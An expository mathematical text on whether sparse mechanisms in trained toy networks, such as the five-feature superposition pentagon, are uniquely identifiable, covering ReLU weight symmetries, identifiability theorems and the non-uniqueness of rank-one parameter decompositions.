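# Identifiability of sparse mechanisms in trained toy networks

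## Toy networks, mechanisms and the meaning of identifiability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by dividing it into parts that a person can study one at a time. Several methods now divide networks automatically. These methods are hard to check on a large language model because nobody knows beforehand what its parts are. Researchers therefore check them on toy networks, which are very small networks trained on artificial tasks, whose parts the researchers believe they already know. A method passes if it returns the expected parts. This check assumes that the toy network has only one correct set of parts. Whether it does is a question of identifiability, which in statistics means whether the evidence supports only one answer.

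### The running example: five features in two dimensions

A neural network turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another, mostly by multiplying it with tables of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix $W$ with columns $W_1, \dots, W_n$ sends the input $x$ to

$$Wx = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n ,$$

so column $W_i$ is the place to which the matrix sends the $i$-th input. Multiplying by one matrix after another amounts to multiplying by a single matrix, which is why networks put a nonlinear step in between. The usual one is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer then has the form $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$. The entries of the middle vector are the neurons, and the bias $b$ sets how large a signal has to be before a neuron responds.

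The toy network that recurs throughout this subject is a close relative of that form. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks of the form

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

to reproduce their own input. In the smallest interesting version $W$ has two rows and five columns. It squeezes five numbers into two, and its transpose $W^\top$ (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) expands the two back to five. The ReLU sits at the output here, and the two-number hidden layer is purely linear. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small, with a weight on each entry for its importance.

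In the toy model, each of the five input coordinates is a feature. In a real network, a feature would be some property of the data, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, though Elhage and colleagues found the word hard to define in general. The toy model's features are sparse. Each one is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If each feature is active (nonzero) 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs are all zeros, 20% have exactly one active feature, and just over 2% have two or more.

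Without the ReLU, a network of this shape can do no better than keep the two most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the inputs are. In one series of networks, Elhage and colleagues found that dense inputs gave the same result as having no ReLU. At 80% sparsity, the network represented four features in the plane as two opposite pairs, and at 90%, all five columns of $W$ formed a pentagon. They call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

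*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the pentagon's exact measurements for the limiting case where every input has exactly one active feature and all features matter equally. Each column has length 1.17046 and each bias is −0.28230. If we number the features in order around the pentagon and set feature 1 to 1 and the others to 0, the product $W^\top W x$ is 1.37 at position 1, 0.42 at the two neighbouring corners and −1.11 at the two far ones. Adding the bias and applying the ReLU gives an output of roughly $(1.09,\ 0.14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.14)$. The far corners add no error because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The neighbours add a small error, which the bias removes if feature 1 is below about two thirds.

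The model is still in use. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) both start from the same formula.

### Taking the weights apart

The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. It maps an input $x$ to $u\,(v^\top x)$, so it measures how much of the direction $v$ the input contains and outputs $u$ scaled by that amount. Because it does nothing else, it is a natural candidate for a smallest unit of computation.

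The pentagon network has an obvious division into such units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, define for each feature $c$ the matrix

$$Z^{(c)} = W_c\, e_c^\top ,$$

where $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. $Z^{(c)}$ is $W$ with every column except the $c$-th blanked out. It reads feature $c$ and writes it to that feature's corner of the pentagon, and the five matrices add up to $W$.

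We now ablate four of the matrices, meaning that we remove them to see what changes. We take the same input as before, with only feature 1 active, and replace both occurrences of $W$ in the formula with $Z^{(1)}$. Position 1 still gives 1.09, but the neighbours fall from 0.14 to 0 because the matrices that carried the leak are gone. The output is therefore nearly the same for this input, and it is exactly the same for any value of feature 1 below two thirds. Even in this tiny case, "without changing the output" has to allow a tolerance.

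$W$ also splits into just two rank-one matrices, for instance one for each row, but almost every input would then need both. With the five column matrices, a typical input needs only one. A decomposition is sparse if a typical input needs few of its parts, however many there are in total.

For larger networks the same idea needs more careful definitions, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the most recent set. Write all the weights of the target network, the one to be taken apart, as a single long vector. A component is another vector of that length, proposed as one mechanism. A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix inside a single weight matrix, and several subcomponents, possibly from different layers, may make up one component. A good decomposition has to meet four requirements:

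- The components sum to the target network's weights (parameter faithfulness).
- Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- The network still works when one removes the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or in part (mechanistic faithfulness).
- Each component contains as little machinery as possible. Without this clause the whole network would qualify as its own single component.

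Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than a test that only removes all the unneeded components at once. If two components push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone does damage. Both might count as unneeded under the laxer test, but mechanistic faithfulness counts them as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues grade how much a subcomponent is needed on a given input, from 0 (freely removable) to 1 (fully needed), and call this grade its causal importance.

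All of this assumes that a mechanism is a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and that can be removed on others without harm. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that typical networks have such parts, reasoning that a network without them could not be decomposed into separable units at all. In a footnote, they add that one must first accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

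### Why the tests use toy networks

Elhage and colleagues built their model to show that superposition happens and to study it in a setting they could fully inspect. They used synthetic data because they had no ground truth for the features of real data. Toy models are also attractive because they are small. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues for toy models at a scale where researchers "can hope to fully reverse engineer the trained networks".

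In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first method to search for components in the sense above. They tested it on three toy networks with what they called known "ground truth mechanisms". One was the pentagon network, whose known mechanisms are the matrices $Z^{(c)}$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced APD's successor, SPD, and tested it on the same networks and some harder variants. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, where a position in a text needs on average 205 of roughly 10,000 active subcomponents. That network's true mechanisms are unknown, so part of the reason to trust VPD there is that its predecessors recovered the correct mechanisms in the toy networks.

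The designer of a toy network chooses its architecture, data and loss, but training determines the weights, so researchers have to argue for what the ground-truth mechanisms are. Braun and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the matrices $Z^{(c)}$: they add up to $W$, a one-feature input needs only one of them, and each has rank one. They cautiously call the matrices "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth. Their argument shows that the matrices satisfy these criteria, but leaves open whether some other set satisfies them equally well.

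### Identifiable, and up to what

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions could in principle determine it. Someone who observes only the sum of two unknown numbers can learn the sum but not the individual numbers, however much data they collect. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed standards of validity.

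"Exactly one" always needs a qualification, because some differences do not count as real differences. Listing the five matrices $Z^{(c)}$ in another order does not produce a new decomposition, and neither does doubling $u$ and halving $v$ in $uv^\top$. Identifiability is therefore stated *up to* such changes, which have to be named. Elhage and colleagues in practice allowed rotations and reflections, since they rotated and flipped their trained pentagons into a common position before comparing them. Permitting too many changes makes identifiability trivial. If any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, the outputs determine the network by definition. Méloux and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which two explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

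For toy networks the claim that there is one right answer runs together three separate questions.

Knowing the network's output on every possible input is not enough to determine its weights. Rotating all five columns of the pentagon by the same angle changes $W$ but not $W^\top W$, so every output stays the same.

*Do the weights fix the decomposition?* Knowing every weight exactly also does not determine how to divide the weights into components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey placed a $2 \times 2$ identity matrix in the middle of the toy model. That matrix equals $pp^\top + qq^\top$ for any perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $q$, so it can be split into two subcomponents in infinitely many ways. Whether this ambiguity is real depends on which decompositions count as equivalent. Grouping the two subcomponents into one component removes it.

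*Does the task fix what training finds?* Here the only evidence is the designer's specification of the architecture, data and loss. Elhage and colleagues report that, with five features in two dimensions, training often stops at a worse arrangement than the best one, a pentagon, because gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights) has trouble moving from one geometry to another. They had to train each network several times and keep the best. One alternative to the pentagon is two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature left out, which *Emergent phases of superposition* would class as a partial representation. This arrangement is much worse. Putting both shapes into Chen and colleagues' closed formula for the loss gives about 0.016 for the pentagon and 0.057 for the two pairs, assuming one active feature per input, equal importance and the best bias for the missing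 feature.

When all features are equally frequent and important, even perfect training would not determine which features sit next to each other, because the loss does not depend on it. Five features can be arranged around a pentagon in $4!/2 = 12$ ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Since a strongly active feature leaks into its neighbours but not into the far corners, these arrangements give twelve different functions with the same loss.

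Training can produce a network that differs from the intended one in more than which polygon it forms. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examined another of the APD test networks, which appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. They traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

A "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Rotating the pentagon changes the weights, but the matrices $Z^{(c)}$ rotate with it, so a method that recovers the columns of one version can recover those of the other. If training ends in two opposite pairs, a method that reports four column matrices is correct, but it would fail a test that used the pentagon as its answer key. Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their answer key from the columns of the trained $W$ rather than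 from what the designer expected training to produce.

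## Weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged

Different sets of weights can give a network exactly the same output on every input. A change from one such set to another is called a weight symmetry. Researchers use decomposition methods to learn about a network's computation, but these methods work on its weights. If a method decomposed two equivalent sets of weights into different mechanisms, its result would depend on which set training happened to reach.

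### Permutation, scaling and rotation

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output:

$$y = 2\,\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 - 1)}_{A} + 5\,\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)}_{B}.$$

On the input $(1, 0)$, neuron A has the value 2 and neuron B the value 1, so $y = 4 + 5 = 9$.

Permuting the hidden neurons reorders the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the same way. The network's function doesn't change, because the output sums the neurons' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 50 neurons has $50!$ orderings, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$.

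We can also multiply A's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. Neuron A becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(30x_1 + 10x_2 - 10)$, with output weight 0.2. On the same input it has the value 20 and still contributes 4. This works for any positive factor $\lambda$ because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It fails for negative factors because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Theorems about ReLU networks usually concern recovering the weights only up to permutation and positive rescaling, as in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021).

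Rotating a hidden layer normally changes the function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation mixes them. The pentagon network allows rotation, as noted earlier, because its hidden layer is linear. Replace $W$ by $QW$, where $Q$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^\top Q = I$). Then

$$(QW)^\top (QW) = W^\top Q^\top Q W = W^\top W ,$$

and the network's output depends on $W$ only through $W^\top W$. For instance, two neighbouring columns of the pentagon might be $(1.170,\ 0)$ and $(0.362,\ 1.113)$. A quarter turn takes them to $(0,\ 1.170)$ and $(-1.113,\ 0.362)$. All the entries have changed, but the inner product of the two columns is 0.42 both times.

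The converse also holds for this network if each output is positive on some open region of the inputs. The pentagon network meets this condition because output $i$ is positive whenever feature $i$ is near 1 and the others are near 0. In that region output $i$ equals $g_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $g_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W^\top W$, so the slopes and offsets of the outputs determine $W^\top W$ and $b$. Two matrices of the same shape with the same $W^\top W$ differ only by an orthogonal factor $Q$, so the weights are unique up to rotation and reflection.

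Inputs with a single active feature are enough to identify the pentagon. They reveal the biases, the length of every column and the inner products of neighbouring columns. They reveal little about the inner products of non-neighbouring columns, because the corresponding outputs are zero. But the known lengths and inner products place each column 72° from the previous one, in either direction, and five such steps must return to the start. This is possible only if all five steps go in the same direction, which gives the pentagon or its mirror image.

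### Redundant neurons and sign flips

Unneeded neurons allow more weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, call a neuron inactive if its input weights or its output weights are all zero. If the input weights are all zero and the neuron has no bias, its output weights can take any value. If the output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any value. ReLU networks can also contain another kind of dead neuron. For example, if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 5)$ is always zero, so its output weights have no effect.

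Another change that preserves the function is to shift output weight between duplicate neurons, which have the same input weights and bias. If two such neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and have output weights 3 and 4, together they contribute $7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. Any other pair of output weights that adds up to 7, such as 10 and −3, gives the same result.

Sign flips are less obvious, since every neuron involved may be doing useful work. They come from the identity

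$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - u .$$

If $u = 3$, both sides are 0, and if $u = -2$, both sides are 2. Reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights and bias therefore changes its contribution by a purely linear term. Usually this alters the function, but if we flip several neurons at once, their linear terms may cancel. One example is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

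On the input $(1, 2)$ the left side is $1 + 2 + 0$ and the right side is $0 + 0 + 3$. No permutation or positive scaling turns one network into the other.

For each neuron, the product of its output weights and its input weights is a rank-one matrix. In general, the flip leaves the function unchanged, apart from a constant that the output bias can absorb, exactly when these matrices add up to zero over the flipped group. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe the ambiguity this way in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They credit an example of it to Ramakrishnan (2026), whose *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* covers networks with one hidden layer.

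### When the function determines the weights

For one hidden layer, a short derivation shows when permutation and scaling are the only symmetries. Suppose every neuron has nonzero input and output weights and no two neurons switch on along the same line. The graph of the function then consists of flat pieces joined along straight creases, one for each neuron, where that neuron's input crosses zero. Across a crease, the slope changes by the neuron's output weight times the length of its input weight vector.

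Any other network of the same size that computes the same function needs one neuron for each crease. Apart from the order and scale of its neurons, it can differ from the original only in which side of its crease each neuron is active on. Switching sides is the sign flip described above, so it is possible only if the rank-one matrices of some group of neurons sum to zero. In the example network, A gives $2 \cdot (3, 1) = (6, 2)$ and B gives $5 \cdot (1, -2) = (5, -10)$. Neither of these is zero, nor is their sum, $(11, -8)$, so the network's weights are unique up to permutation and positive scaling.

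Deeper networks are harder to analyse. For smooth activation functions, results of this kind go back to the early 1990s, in work such as Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman (1994). *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) recounts that the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture comes entirely from changes within single layers, generated by the identity $\tanh(t) = -\tanh(-t)$. ReLU networks also have symmetries that span three or more layers.

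The first theorems for deep ReLU networks needed restrictions. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, and Rolnick and Kording (2020) showed how to reconstruct the weights from the creases in the network's function under geometric assumptions. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, studied when one can recover the weights from finitely many outputs. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) worked with networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

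Grillo and Montúfar point out that some of these results exclude fewer alternative weights than they may seem to. Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction excludes other weights that compute the same function only if those weights satisfy the same geometric assumptions. Phuong and Lampert exclude only generic alternatives, meaning weights outside an exceptional set that a random draw would almost never hit.

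Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, from May 2026, applies to fully connected ReLU networks with biases and a linear output layer, provided that the input layer and every hidden layer have width at least two. For each such architecture, there is a nonempty open set of weights that are determined by the network's function up to permutation and positive scaling. If other weights in the same architecture compute the same function as weights in this set, the two differ only by those operations. "Open" means that a small enough change to weights in the set keeps them in the set.

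The proof uses the creases again. A first-layer neuron's crease is straight, but a later neuron's crease bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's crease, because the slope of its input changes there. The bends therefore show which of the two neurons comes first. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every neuron's crease crosses the creases of all neurons in the adjacent layers, and no crease disappears because a later layer is entirely inactive. Rolnick and Kording's method then recovers the weights, apart from possible sign flips in the last hidden layer. A sign flip would require a cancellation that does not occur with generic weights. Finally, a dimension-counting argument excludes non-generic networks that compute the same function.

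The theorem also gives the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. This is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one scaling factor that can change without affecting the function. For the example network, it is $9 - 2 = 7$.

The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, so the theorem does not show that nearly every trained network has unique weights. Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the set of identifiable weights as an open problem. They also exclude architectures with an input or hidden layer of width one, and conjecture that some of these have no identifiable weights. The tied toy model does not fit the theorem's definition of a network, so it needs the separate argument given above.

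Grillo and Montúfar also show that a network can have no spare neurons and still lack unique weights. This happens on an open set of weights in architectures with at least two hidden layers, widths of at least two throughout, and four or more neurons in the last hidden layer. Suppose that two neurons in the last hidden layer receive nonnegative numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and compute

$$h_1 = 2a_1 + a_2 + 1, \qquad h_2 = a_1 + 3a_2 + 1 .$$

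The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always positive, so their ReLUs do nothing and the pair acts as a linear layer. If the output contains $4h_1 + 3h_2$, we can replace $h_1$ by $h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 = 2.5a_1 + 2.5a_2 + 1.5$ and change the output weights to 4 and 1 without changing the sum. Such changes have two continuous degrees of freedom beyond ordinary scaling.

For exceptional weights, the function may not even determine which layer produces a crease. Grillo and Montúfar give the example $\min\{0, \max\{x_2 - x_1 + 1, -x_2\}\}$, which has three creases meeting at a point. They present three networks that compute it, each producing a different one of the creases in its first layer. Two of these networks have four hidden neurons and the third has three. The networks count as conflicting explanations by the standard of Méloux and colleagues.

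A network can be unidentifiable even when every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable, so checking the layers two at a time is not enough. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs examples of such networks.

For networks with suitable polynomial activation functions and no biases, Kohn and colleagues prove that the weights are unique up to permutation exactly when no neuron is inactive or duplicated. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and deep networks whose activation degrees grow fast enough from layer to layer. The general deep case depends on a conjecture.

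### What the symmetries do to a decomposition

Suppose the weights $\theta$ of a target network are the sum of components $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$. Ablating components fully or partly gives a network with weights $\sum_c m_c \theta_c$, where each $m_c$ is between 0 and 1. Let $T$ be a permutation, a scaling by fixed positive factors or, in the tied toy model, a rotation. $T$ is a linear map on the vector of all weights, and it preserves the function of *every* network with that architecture, including the ablated ones. We can derive how $T$ acts on the decomposition from these two facts.

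Because $T$ is linear, $\sum_c T\theta_c = T\theta$, so the transformed components add up to the transformed weights. Inside the network, $T$ multiplies each weight matrix on the left and right by invertible matrices, which leaves the rank unchanged. A rank-one subcomponent therefore remains a rank-one subcomponent. For ablations,

$$f_{\sum_c m_c T\theta_c} = f_{T\left(\sum_c m_c \theta_c\right)} = f_{\sum_c m_c \theta_c},$$

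where $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes. Every ablation, full or partial, has the same effect on every input as before. The same components are needed on the same inputs, so their causal importance and the sparsity of the decomposition do not change.

In the example network, let each neuron's input weights, bias and output weight form one component. On the input $(1, 0)$, deleting A reduces the output from 9 to 5, whether A has input weights $(3, 1)$ and output weight 2 or the rescaled values $(30, 10)$ and 0.2. If we halve all of A's weights and its bias instead, the original A contributes $1 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - 0.5) = 1$ and the rescaled A contributes $0.1 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(15 - 5) = 1$. Rotating the pentagon network likewise leaves the effect of ablating its column matrices $Z^{(c)}$ unchanged.

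Permutation, scaling and rotation turn each decomposition of the original weights into a corresponding decomposition of the transformed weights. The number of decompositions that meet a set of criteria about sums, ranks and ablations therefore stays the same, whether it is one or several. A fixed set of weights is ambiguous because the same matrix can be written as different sums, and none of these symmetries affects that.

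The other weight changes can alter the parts, because they preserve the intact network's function but not the effect of every ablation. If two duplicate neurons have output weights 3 and 4, deleting one leaves $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ or $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. If the weights are 10 and −3, deleting one leaves $-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ or $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. Relabelling the neurons cannot make these results match, although the difference disappears if we group the duplicates into one component. In the sign-flip example, the input $(1, 2)$ activates two neurons in one network and one in the other, so the networks are not equally sparse on that input if each neuron counts as one component.

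The pair of always-active neurons is an intermediate case. Deleting the first neuron removes $4h_1$ from the output in the original version and $4h_1 + 2h_2$ in the changed one, so treating each neuron as a component gives different components in the two versions. But we can apply the same linear change to the original components, which spreads each of them across both neurons. The transformed components have the same ablation effects as the originals as long as the inputs to both neurons stay nonnegative in the ablated networks.

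### Why rescaling can still affect a method's answer

The relabelling argument covers criteria that refer to sums, ranks and outputs. A numerical search for components may also use quantities that depend on the size of the weights, such as the squared difference between the target weights and the sum of the components, which is used as a penalty to enforce parameter faithfulness.

Suppose that such a method leaves out one neuron of the example network entirely. The penalty is then the sum of the squares of that neuron's weights and bias:

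| Network | Penalty for omitting A | Penalty for omitting B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | $3^2 + 1^2 + (-1)^2 + 2^2 = 15$ | $1^2 + (-2)^2 + 5^2 = 30$ |
| A's input weights and bias × 10, output weight ÷ 10 | $30^2 + 10^2 + (-10)^2 + 0.2^2 = 1100.04$ | $30$ |

Omitting A gives a smaller penalty than omitting B in the original network but a larger one in the rescaled network, even though the effect on the outputs is the same in both networks. If the components add up exactly to the weights, the penalty is zero at every scale and this problem does not arise. It can arise when a method accepts a small error in the sum to meet other goals, such as using fewer components.

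Penalties on singular values have a similar weakness. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The rescaling changes the singular values of the example network's input matrix from about 3.19 and 2.19 to 31.62 and 2.21. The rank is still two, but a penalty on the sizes of the singular values now comes almost entirely from the larger one.

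Permutations and rotations do not cause this problem, since orthogonal matrices preserve both squared distances and singular values. The problem therefore does not arise in the pentagon network, whose only symmetries are rotations and reflections, but it can arise in networks with ReLU neurons in a hidden layer.

How far apart equivalent trained networks can be in scale depends partly on how they were initialised. Assume that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps with no penalty on the weights themselves. Write $w_{\text{in}}$ for a neuron's input weights together with its bias, and $w_{\text{out}}$ for its output weights. Since rescaling the neuron does not change the loss $L$,

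$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}} = w_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}} .$$

The squared lengths of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ therefore change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its initial value during training. For neuron A this difference is $11 - 4 = 7$ in the original network and about 1100 in the rescaled one, so training could not reach both networks from the same starting point. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that symmetries from neurons that act linearly also produce quantities that stay constant during training.

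Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, removes this dependence on the starting point if training runs long enough. Among all scalings of a neuron, the penalty is smallest when $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ have equal length. For neuron A, that means multiplying the original input weights and bias by about 0.78. A researcher could also rescale every neuron to this balance before decomposing the network, or measure the error in a way that ignores scale. Stock and Gribonval represent a network by a vector with one entry for each path through it, and rescaling leaves this vector unchanged. For the path from $x_1$ through A to the output, the product of the weights is $3 \times 2 = 6$ before the rescaling and $30 \times 0.2 = 6$ after it. A researcher can use such products to compare a finished sum of components with the target weights, but the products do not add up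 across components. If we split A into two equal halves, each half has a path product of $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, and the two sum to 3 instead of 6.

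## Why one weight matrix has many rank-one decompositions

Any weight matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so knowing every weight of the target network exactly does not single out one decomposition. Doing so requires further criteria or evidence about how the network uses the matrix.

### Changing the factors without changing the matrix

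A sum of rank-one matrices $u_1v_1^\top + \dots + u_Cv_C^\top$ is also a matrix product. If $U$ has the vectors $u_c$ as its columns and $V$ has the vectors $v_c$, the sum equals $UV^\top$. For any invertible $C \times C$ matrix $A$,

$$W = UV^\top = (UA)(A^{-1}V^\top),$$

because $A$ and its inverse cancel. The columns of $UA$, paired with the rows of $A^{-1}V^\top$, give $C$ new rank-one matrices with the same sum.

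The $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, for example, is a sum along the axes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $A$ is a rotation by 45°, we get a sum along the diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(3, 1)$, the axis subcomponents output $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while the diagonal ones output $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both pairs add up to $(3, 1)$. $A$ doesn't have to be a rotation. For example, if its rows are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the two subcomponents write in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are not perpendicular.

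If $W$ has rank $r$, an invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$ relates any two of its decompositions into exactly $r$ subcomponents. This matrix has $r^2$ degrees of freedom, but $r$ of them only rescale each $u_c$ against its $v_c$. That leaves $r(r-1)$ continuous degrees of freedom, which is 2 for rank 2 and 2,450 for rank 50. Switching between these decompositions changes no weights, unlike rotating the pentagon network.

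### More subcomponents than the rank

A method has to allow more subcomponents than the matrix's rank of two to find the pentagon's five column matrices, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in SPD. This also allows many more decompositions. We can pick any three rank-one $2 \times 5$ matrices, subtract them from $W$, and split the remainder into two more, because a matrix with two rows never has rank above two. A rank-one matrix of this shape has $2 + 5 - 1 = 6$ degrees of freedom, and the sum has to match ten weights, so decompositions have $12 - 10 = 2$ degrees of freedom with two subcomponents and $30 - 10 = 20$ with five.

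Braun and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same construction for whole networks. The components are the weights of several expert networks, each good at one of the target network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it, plus a last component equal to the target weights minus the sum of the experts' weights. These components sum to the target network, and for any given input one expert alone reproduces the target's output, yet the decomposition need not reflect how the target network works. Mechanistic faithfulness excludes this case because restoring some of the supposedly unneeded components would change the output.

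### What singular value decomposition adds

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to choose one sum. It writes

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top ,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_i$ are as well, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive. These conditions imply that $W^\top W = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 v_i v_i^\top$, so $W^\top W$ stretches each $v_i$ by the factor $\sigma_i^2$ without turning it. If the singular values are all different, only one direction has each stretching factor. This fixes $v_i$ up to sign, and then $u_i = Wv_i/\sigma_i$.

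If two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane that they share will do. Both singular values of the $2 \times 2$ identity are 1, so the axis sum and the diagonal sum are both valid SVDs. The same happens with the ideal pentagon. Its matrix satisfies

$$WW^\top = \sum_i W_iW_i^\top = \tfrac52 \times 1.17046^2 \, I \approx 3.42\, I ,$$

so both singular values are about 1.85. A trained pentagon is never perfectly regular, which makes its SVD unique, but small irregularities then determine the directions.

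Even with distinct singular values, SVD returns at most $r$ subcomponents, because its singular vectors are perpendicular and therefore linearly independent. Braun and colleagues point out that SVD so could not recover the toy model's columns, even in principle.

### How sparse use can fix the subcomponents

The sparse decomposition of a matrix depends on the data as well as on the weights. If every input to the $2 \times 2$ identity lies on one of the axes, the axis sum needs one subcomponent per input and the diagonal sum needs two. These counts are reversed if every input is a multiple of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$.

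For a general matrix $W$ with columns $W_1, \dots, W_n$, we can derive a uniqueness result from four assumptions:

- Every input has exactly one active feature, and every feature occurs.
- On inputs with feature $i$, one subcomponent $P_{c(i)}$ suffices, and we can remove the others in any combination without changing the output.
- No column of $W$ is zero, and no two columns are parallel, which rules out opposite directions as well as equal ones.
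- The output reveals the hidden vector, meaning that an ablation that changes the hidden vector also changes the output.

Set feature $i$ to 1, so that the hidden vector is $W_i$. If we remove every subcomponent except $P_{c(i)}$, the output stays the same, so by the last assumption the hidden vector does too. Hence $P_{c(i)}e_i = W_i$. If we then put any other subcomponent $P_c$ back, the hidden vector still cannot change, so $P_c e_i = 0$. Column $i$ therefore equals $W_i$ in $P_{c(i)}$ and zero in every other subcomponent.

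Each subcomponent thus consists of whole columns of $W$, with zeros elsewhere. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, and no two columns of $W$ are parallel, so no subcomponent can contain two of them. The nonzero subcomponents are therefore exactly the matrices $Z^{(i)} = W_ie_i^\top$, in some order. We did not have to fix their number in advance.

The phrase "in any combination" is essential. Suppose we required only that the network work when all the unneeded subcomponents are gone at once. With the pentagon's corners numbered in order,

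$$1.618\,(W_2 + W_5) + 0.618\,(W_3 + W_4) = 0 .$$

We could then add $1.618\,W_2$ to the empty first column of $Z^{(2)}$, $0.618\,W_3$ to the empty first column of $Z^{(3)}$, and so on. The four additions cancel, so the five matrices still add up to $W$, and each keeps rank one. When feature 1 is active, deleting all four altered matrices has no effect, but deleting just one does. Alternatives of this kind have ten degrees of freedom, two for each column.

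The last assumption needs checking for each network. Suppose we decompose the first $W$ in the pentagon network and leave $W^\top$ whole. When feature 1 is 1, outputs 1, 2 and 5 are positive, which gives three linear equations for the two coordinates of the hidden vector. When feature 1 is below about two thirds, at most output 1 is positive, and the hidden vector could move some distance perpendicular to $W_1$ without changing the output. The derivation still works because a subcomponent acts linearly, so one that contributes nothing when feature 1 is 1 also contributes nothing when feature 1 is smaller.

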